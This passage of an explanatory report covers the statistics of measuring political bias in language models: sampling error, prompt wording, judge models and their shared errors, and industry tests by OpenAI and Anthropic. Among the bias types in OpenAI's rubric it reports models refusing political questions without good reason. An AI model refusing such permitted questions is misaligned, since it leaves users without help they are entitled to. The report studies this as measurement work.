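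The standard error depends on whether the claim is about this list of statements or a wider population of them. A model might always agree with 19 of a test's 38 statements and never with the other 19. If a tester collects ten answers to each, the standard error of the agreement rate is zero for a claim about this list in this wording, because another run would give the same result. For a claim about the wider population, it is about 0.08. A tester who treats the 380 answers as independent gets 0.026, which is wrong for both claims.

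Even the larger error bar is valid only if the 38 statements were drawn at random. The Wahl-O-Mat favours statements that divide the parties, and a standard error doesn't correct for this selection.

### A worked example with 38 statements

Suppose the list of 38 statements is fixed, each statement has one wording, and the model agrees with each statement 50% of the time. The tester collects ten samples per statement, 380 in all, and scores agreement as 1 and disagreement as 0.

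Standard error of the mean = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 380) ≈ 0.026

To find out whether a new system prompt changes the result, the tester runs the test again with the new prompt. Both means contain sampling noise, so the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large as that of either mean, about 0.036.

A difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true shift were exactly that large, the test would detect it only about half the time, because noise would push the observed difference below the threshold as often as above it. To be detected 80% of the time (80% power), the true shift must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that. With a standard error of 0.036, the smallest shift the test can reliably detect is therefore (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.036, or about 0.10. That is equivalent to nearly four of the 38 statements switching from "never agrees" to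 "always agrees".

| Samples per statement | Standard error of the mean | Standard error of a difference | Smallest shift detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.115 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.03 |

Halving the detectable shift takes four times as many samples. Sampling noise is also greatest when the chance of agreement is 50%. If the model agreed with every statement either 10% or 90% of the time, ten samples would be enough to detect a shift of about 0.06.

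The number of questions limits what a test can show about a model's politics beyond the questions asked. Miller gives a formula for the smallest detectable difference between two models when the questions represent a wider population of questions. In one example, the true difference between the models varies from question to question with a standard deviation of a third. A test with 38 questions could not then reliably detect an average difference below about 0.15, however many samples the tester took. Detecting a difference of 0.03 would require 969 questions. Miller's values are invented and describe tests with right and wrong answers, but they suggest that a questionnaire of 38 or 62 statements can support only fairly coarse claims about a model's politics in general.

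### A thousand repeats of one prompt

In the wording experiment by Röttger and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored -1.9 on the social axis under one prompt and -4.4 under another. Running the first prompt a thousand times would give a precise estimate near -1.9, with a confidence interval that excludes -4.4, even though the same model scored -4.4 under an equally reasonable wording.

An invented example shows how little the repeats help. It uses the fixed list of 38 statements, with V_sample = 0.10, V_wording = 0.05 and V_shared = 0.0025. This value of V_shared means that changing the introduction typically moves average agreement by 5 percentage points.

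| Wordings | Samples per wording | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 380 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 38,000 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 1 | 380 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 10 | 3,800 | 0.020 |

Increasing the repeats a hundredfold barely changes the standard error, while spreading the original 380 answers over ten wordings cuts it by more than half. A tester who calculated the error from the 1,000 repeats alone would understate it, reporting 0.0016 instead of 0.062.

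Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, reaches the same conclusion with simulated data on language models that grade learners' English. Five runs of the same model and prompt raised reliability only from 0.74 to 0.78. Four runs with different prompts raised it to 0.84, and four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Agreement between repeated runs of a single configuration was high, at 0.93, but this does not measure agreement across prompts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt has a repeat reliability of exactly 1, even if every rewording changes its answer.

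Messing found the problem in real data. In two applications, one on safety and one in which models annotated political text, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. In a third, models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. With a single judge and prompt, the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the right value only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons. They contained it even less often as the sample grew, because they narrowed around the result of that one judge and prompt.

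Wording does not always matter this much. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Messing found that four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Differences between questions accounted for most of the error, so adding questions was the better use of the budget. By contrast, the political texts that Amayuelas and colleagues collected varied mostly from prompt to prompt. Messing recommends a small pilot study that varies everything at once, to see where the variance is before spending the rest of the budget.

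The number of wordings needed also depends on what counts as a rewording. Messing excluded a fifth MMLU prompt because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off as a result. Including it would have raised the share of the error due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Under Kishore's rule, a paraphrase that changes what is measured is a different test. *Navigating the digital spectrum* includes an introduction with the instruction to accept a statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", which by that rule arguably belongs in a separate test. Averaging its results with those from neutral introductions combines answers to two different questions into one score.

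### What political studies have collected

Röttger and colleagues say that six early Political Compass studies that didn't report their settings very likely ran each prompt once at a non-zero temperature. This matches the first row of the table for 38 statements, where only a very large shift would be distinguishable from noise.

Motoki and colleagues gave the test in 100 random orders and found substantial variation between runs, according to Röttger and colleagues. Averaging over 100 orders reduces both sampling noise and the influence of earlier statements on later ones. But reordering the statements doesn't change their wording, so the average still includes any effect of the wording.

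*Navigating the digital spectrum* uses 300 versions of the test, with different wordings and formats, instead of sampling the same version repeatedly. If scores varied between versions with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the average would be about 0.06 points across all 300 versions and about 0.22 points for a single language, which has about 21 versions. Debevc and colleagues call 300 a pragmatic compromise between precision and the amount of computing required, and warn that it is too few to identify every interaction between factors.

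Amayuelas and colleagues checked the reliability of their results by repeatedly splitting the ten neutral passages for each combination of model, language and topic into two groups of five and correlating the two groups' averages. After averaging over the 11 models, the correlation was 0.870, and they project that it would be 0.930 for all ten passages. For single combinations of model, language and topic, the correlation was only 0.398.

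The paper doesn't make it fully clear whether the reliability of 0.398 is for five passages or has also been projected to ten, but it is almost certainly for five. If 12% of the variance is between combinations and 88% within them, the expected reliability is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.88/5) ≈ 0.41 for five passages and 0.58 for ten. By the same calculation, a reliability of 0.8 requires about 30 prompts per combination, and 0.9 requires about 66.

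Low reliability here means that the noise is large compared with the differences between combinations. Those differences may be small, so the measurements are not necessarily unusually noisy. Still, ten passages are too few to say with confidence where one model stands on immigration in Greek, even though the overall pattern across languages and topics is well supported.

### Questions that come in groups

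Answers to related statements are often correlated. Ten paraphrases of a statement on rent control have more in common with each other than with a statement on policing, and so do three different statements about taxes. Each such group is called a cluster. If every cluster contains c answers and the correlation between answers in a cluster is ρ, the variance of the mean is 1 + (c − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent answers.

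Faulborn and colleagues collected 8,010 answers from each model, 90 for each of 89 statements. If half of the answers agree with the statement and all are independent, the standard error of the share that agree is about 0.006. If answers to the same statement have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 0.038. The larger standard error applies to claims about political statements in general. Differences between the 89 statements aren't a source of error in a claim about only those statements.

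Miller found that allowing for clusters made the standard error about three times as large on a reading test in which many questions share a passage, and nearly twice as large on a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages. A translated political questionnaire closely resembles the mathematics test, because 38 statements in ten languages are not 380 independent questions. When the clusters are equal in size, a tester can average the answers within each cluster and calculate the standard error from those averages.

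Some groups of related questions make the result more precise. When a test includes both a statement and its reverse, for example, a model's tendency to agree cancels out. A tester who treats the two answers as independent will then overestimate the error.

### Comparing two conditions question by question

When two models, or two versions of one model, answer the same questions, the tester can calculate the difference on each question first and then average the differences. The variance of such a paired comparison is

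Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term is large when both versions tend to agree with the same statements. Suppose agreement rates vary across 38 statements with a standard deviation of 0.35, and a new system prompt raises the average by 0.08. If the statements are treated as a sample from a wider population, an unpaired comparison has a standard error of about 0.080, so the shift is not statistically significant. If the rates before and after have a correlation of 0.9, the paired standard error is about 0.025 and the same shift is clearly significant.

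Wang shows how much pairing questions and averaging over repeated answers can help detect smaller differences on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. In an unpaired comparison of two typical models, a difference had to reach 11 percentage points to be significant. Either method alone lowered this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowered it to between 2 and 4. A difference would have to be about 1.4 times as large as these thresholds to be detected with 80% power. Wang's data come only from tests with correct answers, and political tests may benefit less or more.

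Both conditions should also use the same wordings. This removes the effect of a wording that moves both scores equally, but not of one that moves them differently, as "perceives" did with Mistral and GPT-3.5. Messing found a similar problem on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a leaderboard for coding agents, where the software around the model affects some models more than others. The published error bars, which counted only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Once Messing included the variation between tasks and the uneven effect of the software, they separated none. Two versions of the same model are more likely to react to a wording in the same way, but only a test with several wordings can confirm that they do.

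### When a behaviour never appears

Some political failures are rare, such as a chatbot telling a user which party to vote for. If a tester sees no cases in N samples, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which would wrongly suggest that the behaviour never occurs. A better approach is to ask how common it could be and still have a 5% chance of not appearing at all. If the behaviour has probability p in each sample, the answer comes from

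(1 − p)^N = 0.05

If none of N sampled answers shows the behavior being tested for, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/N when N is large. This is known as the rule of three. With no cases in 380 answers, the upper bound is about 0.8%, so a service with a million such conversations a day could still produce nearly 8,000 cases a day. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 samples without a case. If one case appears, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/N.

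The bound of 0.8% applies to the average over the 38 prompts tested. Each prompt has only ten samples, so the upper bound for any one of them is about 26%. The bound is also weaker for a wider population of prompts. If each prompt either always or never triggers the behaviour, repeating it adds no information, so the tester in effect has 38 observations and an upper bound of nearly 8%. When looking for rare behaviour, 380 different prompts with one sample each are therefore usually better than 38 prompts with ten.

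## Studies that change the judge

The judge is the person or model that scores free text for political slant. If a judge scores essays as further left than they are, collecting more essays will reduce sampling error but won't correct the judge's error. Researchers look for such errors by having another model or human raters score the same texts, or by changing the judge's instructions.

### How a judge turns a text into a score

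A judge model receives the text and a rubric, which is a set of instructions on what to look for. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025), the rubric was two yes-or-no questions: whether the text had a left or liberal view, and whether it had a right or conservative one. The score was the difference between the two answers, so a text that argues for both sides gets zero, as does a text with no political content.

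The rubric also sets a scale. *Poli-Bias*, which compares a model's treatment of two countries in the same conflict scenario, scores each of five kinds of inconsistency from 0 to 3 and describes what each score means. A 1 is a small difference that leaves the conclusions the same, and a 3 could mean different legal conclusions from identical facts. The judges in *PoliticsBench* use a scale from 0 to 20. Khetan and Khetan consider this more precise than necessary because they noticed that the judges first described a trait in words such as "moderate" or "strong" and then converted the word into a number.

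Tests of even-handedness usually show the judge two texts together rather than one at a time, because the judge has to compare how the model treated each side. The order of the texts can then affect the verdict, so *Poli-Bias* scores every pair twice, once in each order, and averages the results.

Finally, the tester can use the score that the judge writes or read the probabilities that the judge assigns to the possible scores, which also show how uncertain it is. Suppose a judge uses a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right) and gives a text a 50% chance of a 2, a 40% chance of a 3 and a 10% chance of a 4. At temperature zero it writes "2", but its expected score is 2.6.

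Judges that return probabilities can be more easily swayed by the order of the answers and by claims about what most people prefer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared seven ordinary judge models with eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. The task was to pick the better of two answers to general questions, not to rate political slant. For the decision models, swapping the two answers changed up to 24 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the same prompt did. For the ordinary judges released in 2026, the difference was at most 6. Two of the decision models were built on one of the ordinary judges, Qwen3.8 27B. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, these two changed 26 and 27 verdicts in 100, compared with 6 for Qwen. Their extra training,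 rather than the lack of written text, may have caused this, so the result doesn't show that reading probabilities from an ordinary model has the same effect.

### Errors that keep the order and errors that change it

A judge with a constant offset shifts every model's score by the same amount. Other errors depend on which model wrote the text or which side it favours (statisticians call this an interaction). The table shows both kinds of error for four invented models, scored from -1 (left) to +1 (right). The reference column gives each model's correct score.

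| Invented model | Reference | Judge with a constant offset | Judge that mistakes hedging for neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, writes openly | -0.30 | -0.50 | -0.30 |
| B, writes openly | -0.10 | -0.30 | -0.10 |
| C, hedges its arguments | -0.40 | -0.60 | -0.05 |
| D, writes openly | +0.20 | 0.00 | +0.20 |

The constant offset preserves the models' order from left to right and the distances between them. It also cancels out when a tester compares two versions of the same model. But it changes which model appears most neutral, because D now scores exactly zero and B, the model that is actually most neutral, scores -0.30. A company's claim that its chatbot is the closest to the centre therefore depends on the judge's zero point.

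The judge that counts hedging as neutrality gives three models exactly the right score. But it ranks C, the model furthest to the left, as the most neutral, and no fixed adjustment would correct the ranking without making the other scores wrong.

A judge's errors can also differ between left-wing and right-wing texts. For example, a judge might score mildly right-wing texts correctly (+0.4) but score mildly left-wing ones (-0.4) as neutral (0). A model that writes half of each would then score +0.2 instead of 0, and a model that writes only mildly left-wing texts would score 0 instead of -0.4.

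With two judges, a tester can subtract one judge's score from the other's for each model. If the difference is about the same for all models, the judges differ by an offset. If it varies, at least one judge has an error that depends on the model. An error that both judges make cancels out, so the tester cannot find it this way.

### Three judges who agreed on the wrong centre

Khetan and Khetan chose three judges with different political leanings for *PoliticsBench*. In their early runs, Grok 4.1 had been the furthest right of the models, GPT-4.1 mini the furthest left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet relatively central. The judges agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.84 to 0.91. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and the weighted version gives partial credit when ratings are close but not identical.

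The researchers also had the judges score three control texts on the benchmark's scale, which runs from -100 (right) to +100 (left). The left-leaning text averaged +50.1 and the right-leaning one -62.3, so the judges could clearly tell the sides apart. But the balanced text averaged +15.5, with a standard deviation of only 1.59. The judges agreed almost perfectly on a score that was too far left, and the high kappa did not reveal this shared error because kappa measures only agreement.

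The benchmark counts nuance as liberal and moral certainty as conservative, which could account for most of the shift. Suppose a judge gives a balanced text 18 out of 20 for nuance and 5 for certainty. With the benchmark's weights, these two ratings alone add up to 12 points on the left. Judges of any political leaning would produce that result if they followed the rubric, so a more diverse panel can't fix it.

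The off-centre zero affects the benchmark's conclusions. In its overall scores, seven of the eight models are between 25 and 39 points to the left, and Grok is 8 points to the right. Moving every score 15.5 points to the right would put the seven at 9 to 23 points to the left and Grok at 23 to the right, about as far from the centre as the most left-leaning model. This correction is rough because it comes from a single balanced text and the shift probably isn't constant. A model that writes bluntly gains fewer points for nuance, so moving Grok the full 15.5 points may put it too far right.

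### Scoring the same answers with another model family

*Poli-Bias* tested seven open models with Claude Opus 4.5 as the main judge, then rescored all the pairs with GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. On a scale from 0 to 15, where higher means more unequal treatment, GLM's averages for countries in conflict or political tension were 1.52 to 2.17 points above Claude's. Most of the gap is a constant offset of at least 1.5 points, which is large because Claude's scores for the seven models range only from 2.87 to 4.96.

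The two judges ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93. For seven models without ties, that value means that two pairs of neighbours swapped places. The remaining variation in the offset, up to 0.65 points, could produce such swaps. For example, Claude scored the three worst models 4.96, 4.95 and 4.53, so a difference of that size could reorder them. Changing the judge therefore preserves the broad ranking but may reorder models with similar scores.

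Scores for individual pairs of answers show the same pattern. The intraclass correlation, which equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89 when the researchers ignored constant differences between the judges and 0.74 when they counted them. The judges' scores led to the same statistical conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons.

A judge might also be biased for or against Russia or Israel. To check, the researchers hid the country names in a subset of the prompts and answers and had both judges score them again. Claude's masked scores agreed with its original ones at 0.97, compared with 0.99 when it scored the unmasked texts again. Hiding the names lowered the scores for real countries in conflict or tension by only 0.20 points more than it lowered those for fictional countries. The names therefore had little influence on Claude's scores. Masking is harder for domestic politics, because a judge can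 recognise an argument for gun rights without seeing the name of a party.

Anthropic ran a similar check on its test of even-handedness, which normally uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, by having GPT-5 score a sample of 250 prompts. The two judges differed most on Meta's Llama 4, and Anthropic's staff read the answers to find out why. One reason was that GPT-5 sometimes accepted polite non-answers as even-handed. It also accepted some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one had clearly better arguments and evidence. Claude marked down both kinds of pair.

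This disagreement looks like the hedging column of the invented table. It matters most for models that often give polite non-answers, and it can change their rank. Anthropic attributes it to the judges giving different weight to parts of the same rubric. A more explicit rubric could specify whether a non-answer counts as unequal treatment, and the tester should decide that before looking at the scores.

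Anthropic also read the two judges' verdicts differently. It used token probabilities for Claude but written output for GPT-5, whose probabilities were not available. Suppose Claude gives one pair a 55% probability of being even-handed and another 95%. A tester who requires 60% would fail the first pair, although a written verdict might be "even-handed" for both. Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't set the same confidence threshold for the two judges, so some of the gap between their results may come from how their verdicts were read.

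### Judging a relative

A judge may favour texts from its own model family, perhaps because they resemble its own writing. *Poli-Bias* avoided the problem by testing no Anthropic models. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that Claude was both a judge and a subject in *PoliticsBench*. Grok 4.1 was also both, and GPT-4.1 mini judged a newer GPT model.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, report a possible case of a judge favouring a model from its own family. Ten models judged whether answers to difficult questions were correct, and were given the right answers for reference. In at least 96.6% of its errors, Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted a wrong answer rather than rejecting a right one. Another Gemini model had written all 600 answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been favouring its own family, or it may be lenient with any model's answers.

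Separating the two explanations requires at least two judges from different model families, and texts from both families. Suppose a Claude judge gives Claude 94 points for even-handedness and GPT 90, while a GPT judge gives Claude 91 and GPT 92. Claude is ahead by 4 points with the Claude judge and behind by 1 with the GPT judge, a difference of 5. General leniency can't explain that difference, because it would raise both of a judge's scores. The scores don't show which judge is at fault, or whether both are, but a third judge from an unrelated family, or human raters, would help.

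### The same judge with a different scale

Researchers often choose the rating scale by habit. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested how much the choice matters. Five models rated the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from US news articles on 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed either whole numbers or decimals, and either did or didn't include negative numbers. The researchers converted every score r to a common range from 0 to 1, where a and b are the ends of the scale:

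z = (r − a) / (b − a)

They then divided the range into equal thirds for left, centre and right. Changing one feature of the scale moved 13% to 15% of the sentences into another category. Adding a detailed rubric had almost no effect on that share.

Some of these changes would occur even with a perfectly consistent judge. Suppose a judge places a sentence at 0.36, slightly left of centre, and always picks the nearest available number. On a scale from 1 to 5, the nearest is 2, which converts to 0.25 and counts as left. On a scale from 0 to 10, the nearest is 4, which converts to 0.4 and counts as centre. This rounding affects the share of "left-leaning" answers more than it affects the average score. Jo and colleagues recommend repeating the main analysis with at least one other scale.

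Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared the effects of the judge model, the prompt and the rating scale in one experiment. They crossed ten models with three levels of prompt detail and four scales, which gave 120 judge designs, and compared the results with human ratings. The judges rated short sentences for sentiment and toxicity, not political slant, so the results show how these choices can affect a judge's ratings but not how large the effect would be in a political test.

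On average across judge designs, ratings differed from the human average by only 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Changing the model shifted the average by up to 0.39 points for sentiment and 0.53 for toxicity. Each model tended to rate either too high or too low on both tasks, consistent with a constant offset. Changing only the scale moved toxicity ratings by up to 0.93 points, mainly because of the scale from -3 to +3. The researchers suspect that models read the zero as "neutral" when it was meant as the midpoint between harmless and highly toxic. This problem seems less likely for political slant, where zero means neutral. Jo and colleagues found political ratings much less sensitive to the scale than toxicity ratings.

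No model was the best judge under every combination of prompt and scale. GLM-5.3 agreed most closely with the human toxicity ratings in four of the twelve combinations, but ranked ninth out of ten in two others. A team that changes the prompt or scale after picking a judge should check the judge again.

### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

To save money, a tester may send a judge many texts in one conversation. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) examined whether the earlier verdicts affect the later ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about nonpolitical material (computer code, forum comments and meals), either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly "yes" or mostly "no".

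The history changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. The effect was roughly twice as large for items the model was already uncertain about, and five earlier verdicts had as much influence as fifty. Temkit concludes that judges drift towards their earlier answers. However, the paper's formula counts such drift as positive and the reported average is negative, so the direction of the effect is less clear than its size. About 7% of the answers could not be classified as yes or no, and the effect would nearly disappear under the least favourable assumption about them.

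Even a small effect could matter in a political test. If a judge scores 50 one-sided essays from one chatbot and then 50 from another, any influence of the first batch on the second batch's scores will look like a difference between the chatbots. The effect was also largest on doubtful items, and slant is often a matter of doubt. Temkit's remedy is to start a new conversation for each item, which costs more but removes the problem.

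### How well people agree about slant

Testers usually validate a judge model by comparing it with human raters. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three people labelled political documents as left, centre or right, and each pair agreed on an average of 64.0% of the documents. GPT-4o agreed with a human rater 62.7% of the time, GPT-4o mini 60.0%, and a small Llama model 38.4%, which is not far above the 33% expected from random labels.

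A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, so GPT-4o could still improve even though it seems to have matched the agreement between raters. Suppose that for every text, three quarters of people would choose one label and a quarter would choose another. Two random people would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), while a judge that always chose the majority's label would agree with a random person 75% of the time.

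A judge that agrees with human raters as often as they agree with each other can still be politically biased. The raters' disagreements may go in both directions and largely cancel out in an average, but the judge's errors will add up if it calls a text "centre" whenever it disagrees with a rater who chose "left". Testers should report which labels the judge confuses, as well as how often it is wrong.

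People agree more easily on whether a text is slanted than on which way it leans. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral and 0.65 on which way it leaned. Alpha is another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and the researchers had set 0.67 as the minimum acceptable value. Judging direction involved three categories instead of two, which may explain part of the difference.

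*NewsBench* (2026) compares an AI judge's labels of political lean with the labels experts settled on after resolving their disagreements. The judge's F1 score, which counts both missed and false labels, was 0.79 when common labels counted for more and 0.73 when all three labels counted equally. The judge must therefore have been weaker on at least one of the less common labels. If that label is a political side, the judge's error depends on the side, and the higher score partly hides this.

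Agreement can be much higher on other material. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) reports that GPT-4o matched trained coders on the slant of television news with a weighted kappa of 0.87, nearly the same as the 0.88 between the coders. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.63 between the average of three judge models and the average of three people, but the researchers deliberately drew the 100 chatbot answers from the condition in which the judges disagreed most. *Poli-Bias* shows how much the choice of texts matters. Claude's agreement with two human annotators was 0.69 on 25 randomly chosen pairs and fell to 0.50 when the researchers added 25 pairs picked for strong disagreement. The annotators' agreement with each other fell only from 0.81 to 0.75. A judge validated on easy texts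 may therefore do much worse on subtle ones, which are probably the most common in a modern chatbot's output.

Two or three raters also can't represent both sides of an electorate. Suppose a judge agrees with left-wing raters 80% of the time and with right-wing raters 50% of the time. On a panel with equal numbers from each side, its overall agreement is 65%, the same as for a judge that agrees with both groups 65% of the time. Readers can tell the two judges apart only if the study reports agreement separately for each group.

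Collecting such figures requires many raters whose politics are known. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) has a suitable design. Four models and 354 people in the US rated news articles for bias under 24 definitions, and the people stated their own political orientation. Their average was 2.99 on a scale from 0 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), somewhat to the liberal side of the 3.5 midpoint. A judge tuned to match the average rating of such a group would place the centre where that group does. The large US survey by Hall, Westwood and Grimmer needs no judge model because it measures the public's perception directly.

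### What a panel of judges can correct

The usual remedy for an unreliable judge is to average the ratings of several. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three models reduced the typical deviation from the human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. If the three models' errors were fully independent and equal in size, averaging would reduce the deviation by about 42% (1 − 1/√3), so the errors in that experiment must have been largely independent. Some models rated too high and others too low, so averaging cancelled out much of the error.

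Averaging does much less when judges make the same mistakes on the same texts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority's. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is then

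effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With this correlation, the formula gives 2.18 votes for nine judges, 1.68 for three, and only about 2.6 for an unlimited number.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous mistake would have been almost impossible. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. Claude and Gemini were the most strongly correlated pair, and a panel with one judge from each family was worth 1.93 independent votes.

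The majority of 100 people isn't always right about an ambiguous sentence, so some of the shared "errors" in Kohli's study may be reasonable readings. But ambiguity can't be the main reason for the shared errors, because the number of effective votes rose only to 2.67 on items where at least 80% of the people agreed. Kohli's task has nothing to do with politics, so the correlation between judges of political slant could be higher or lower. A tester can measure it with the same formula on a set of texts labelled by people.

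The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged each judge's error over hundreds of sentences and found that the averages pointed in different directions. Kohli measured errors on individual items and found that many judges failed on the same ones. A panel of judges rating political texts can have both problems. If three judges place every text 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 points too far to the left, their average is 0.2 points too far to the left, and adding ten judges with similar offsets will not bring this error to zero.

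The judges in such a panel agree with one another, so only outside evidence can expose the errors they share. Control texts can do this cheaply if people from both political sides have agreed on where the texts belong. They should include hedged and blunt versions of the same position, since tone can affect the score. Human raters add more independent judgment than another model would. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same tasks, about twice as many as the nine models.

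## Tests of chatbots as people use them

Few users ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire or a ballot paper. OpenAI, Anthropic, *The Washington Post* and a team of American political scientists have tried to test chatbots on requests closer to those users make, and their results seem hard to reconcile. OpenAI estimates that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT responses shows any sign of political bias, while the Post found that an OpenAI model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers.

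### OpenAI's five ways of asking

OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts for its October 2025 test. They cover 100 topics from US party platforms and cultural disputes, with five questions on each, ranging from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". In the charged liberal question on immigration, the user asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization". In the charged conservative one, the user complains of an invasion and asks why the military isn't stopping it. In the neutral one, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

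GPT-5 thinking, the reasoning version of OpenAI's then-newest model, scored each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looked for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- emphasizing one side when the user hasn't asked for only one
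- refusing a political question without good reason

OpenAI reports what it calls "worst-case" scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. An overall score doesn't show how bias is distributed across answers. The average is 0.107 if all 500 answers score 0.107, but also if 450 score 0.05 and 50 score 0.62.

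The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones. This difference is hard to interpret because the five questions on a topic differ in content as well as slant. On family life, the neutral question is "Are young moms happy?", while the charged conservative one asks why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. An answer may score worse because the question is harder to answer fairly, regardless of which side the question favors.

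Charged questions make up two fifths of the set, although OpenAI says typical users ask neutral or slightly slanted ones. This makes sense for a stress test, but it means the overall score probably overstates the bias in a typical political answer.

### Why a rate over all traffic says little about politics

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, which is where the estimate of less than 0.01% comes from. Much of that traffic has nothing to do with politics. A response that fixes a spreadsheet formula counts toward the total, although it had practically no chance of being politically biased. If only political responses can be biased, then

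biased share of all responses = political share × biased share of political responses

OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low both because politically slanted questions are rare and because the model is robust. It doesn't say what share of responses are political, so readers can't work out how often those responses are biased.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. The table uses these two shares and two invented ones to show how common bias could be within each group of conversations if 0.01% of all responses were biased and all the biased responses were in that group.

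| Group of responses | Share of all traffic | Highest possible rate of bias in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that touches on politics | 5.75% | 0.17% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 2% |
| Questions on contested policies (invented) | 0.05% | 20% |
| Angry questions on contested policies (invented) | 0.0125% | 80% |

The first two rows are rough, because ChatGPT's users may differ from Claude's and because Anthropic counted conversations while OpenAI counted responses. If politics made up 5.75% of ChatGPT's traffic and half of the political responses were biased by OpenAI's standard, the overall rate of biased responses would be nearly 3%, almost 300 times OpenAI's estimate. The estimate still rules out bias that widespread, but bias could be frequent in a small class of requests.

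The overall rate of bias also depends on when OpenAI took the sample. On Election Day in November 2026, about 10% of US Claude.ai conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If the rate of bias within political conversations had stayed the same, the overall rate that day would have been about 1.7 times as high as in the week covered by the earlier analysis, without any change in the model.

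OpenAI also doesn't say what score a response in the traffic sample needed to count as biased. A non-zero score can't have been enough, since even the reference answers scored above zero. The threshold has to be strict when nearly all responses are harmless. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 1,000 would produce a rate of at least 0.1%, ten times the published figure. But a stricter threshold also makes the judge miss more mild slant.

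Based on Anthropic's figures, the tests may also miss some of the most consequential conversations. People asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations in the October analysis, which is about 25 conversations even if the whole sample was American. During the midterms, however, they were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures than on other contests. All four tests concentrate on national controversies, so they show little about how a chatbot compares two candidates for county judge.

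### Anthropic's mirrored requests

Anthropic published its test in November 2025. It consists of 1,350 mirrored pairs of requests on 150 topics, covering nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican health-care policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the model had helped both sides equally well, and using GPT-5 as the judge gave broadly similar results.

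| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | none | lowest setting |
| Grok 4 | 96% | its own | on |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Claude.ai's | off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Claude.ai's | off |
| GPT-5 | 89% | none | low |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | its own | not specified |

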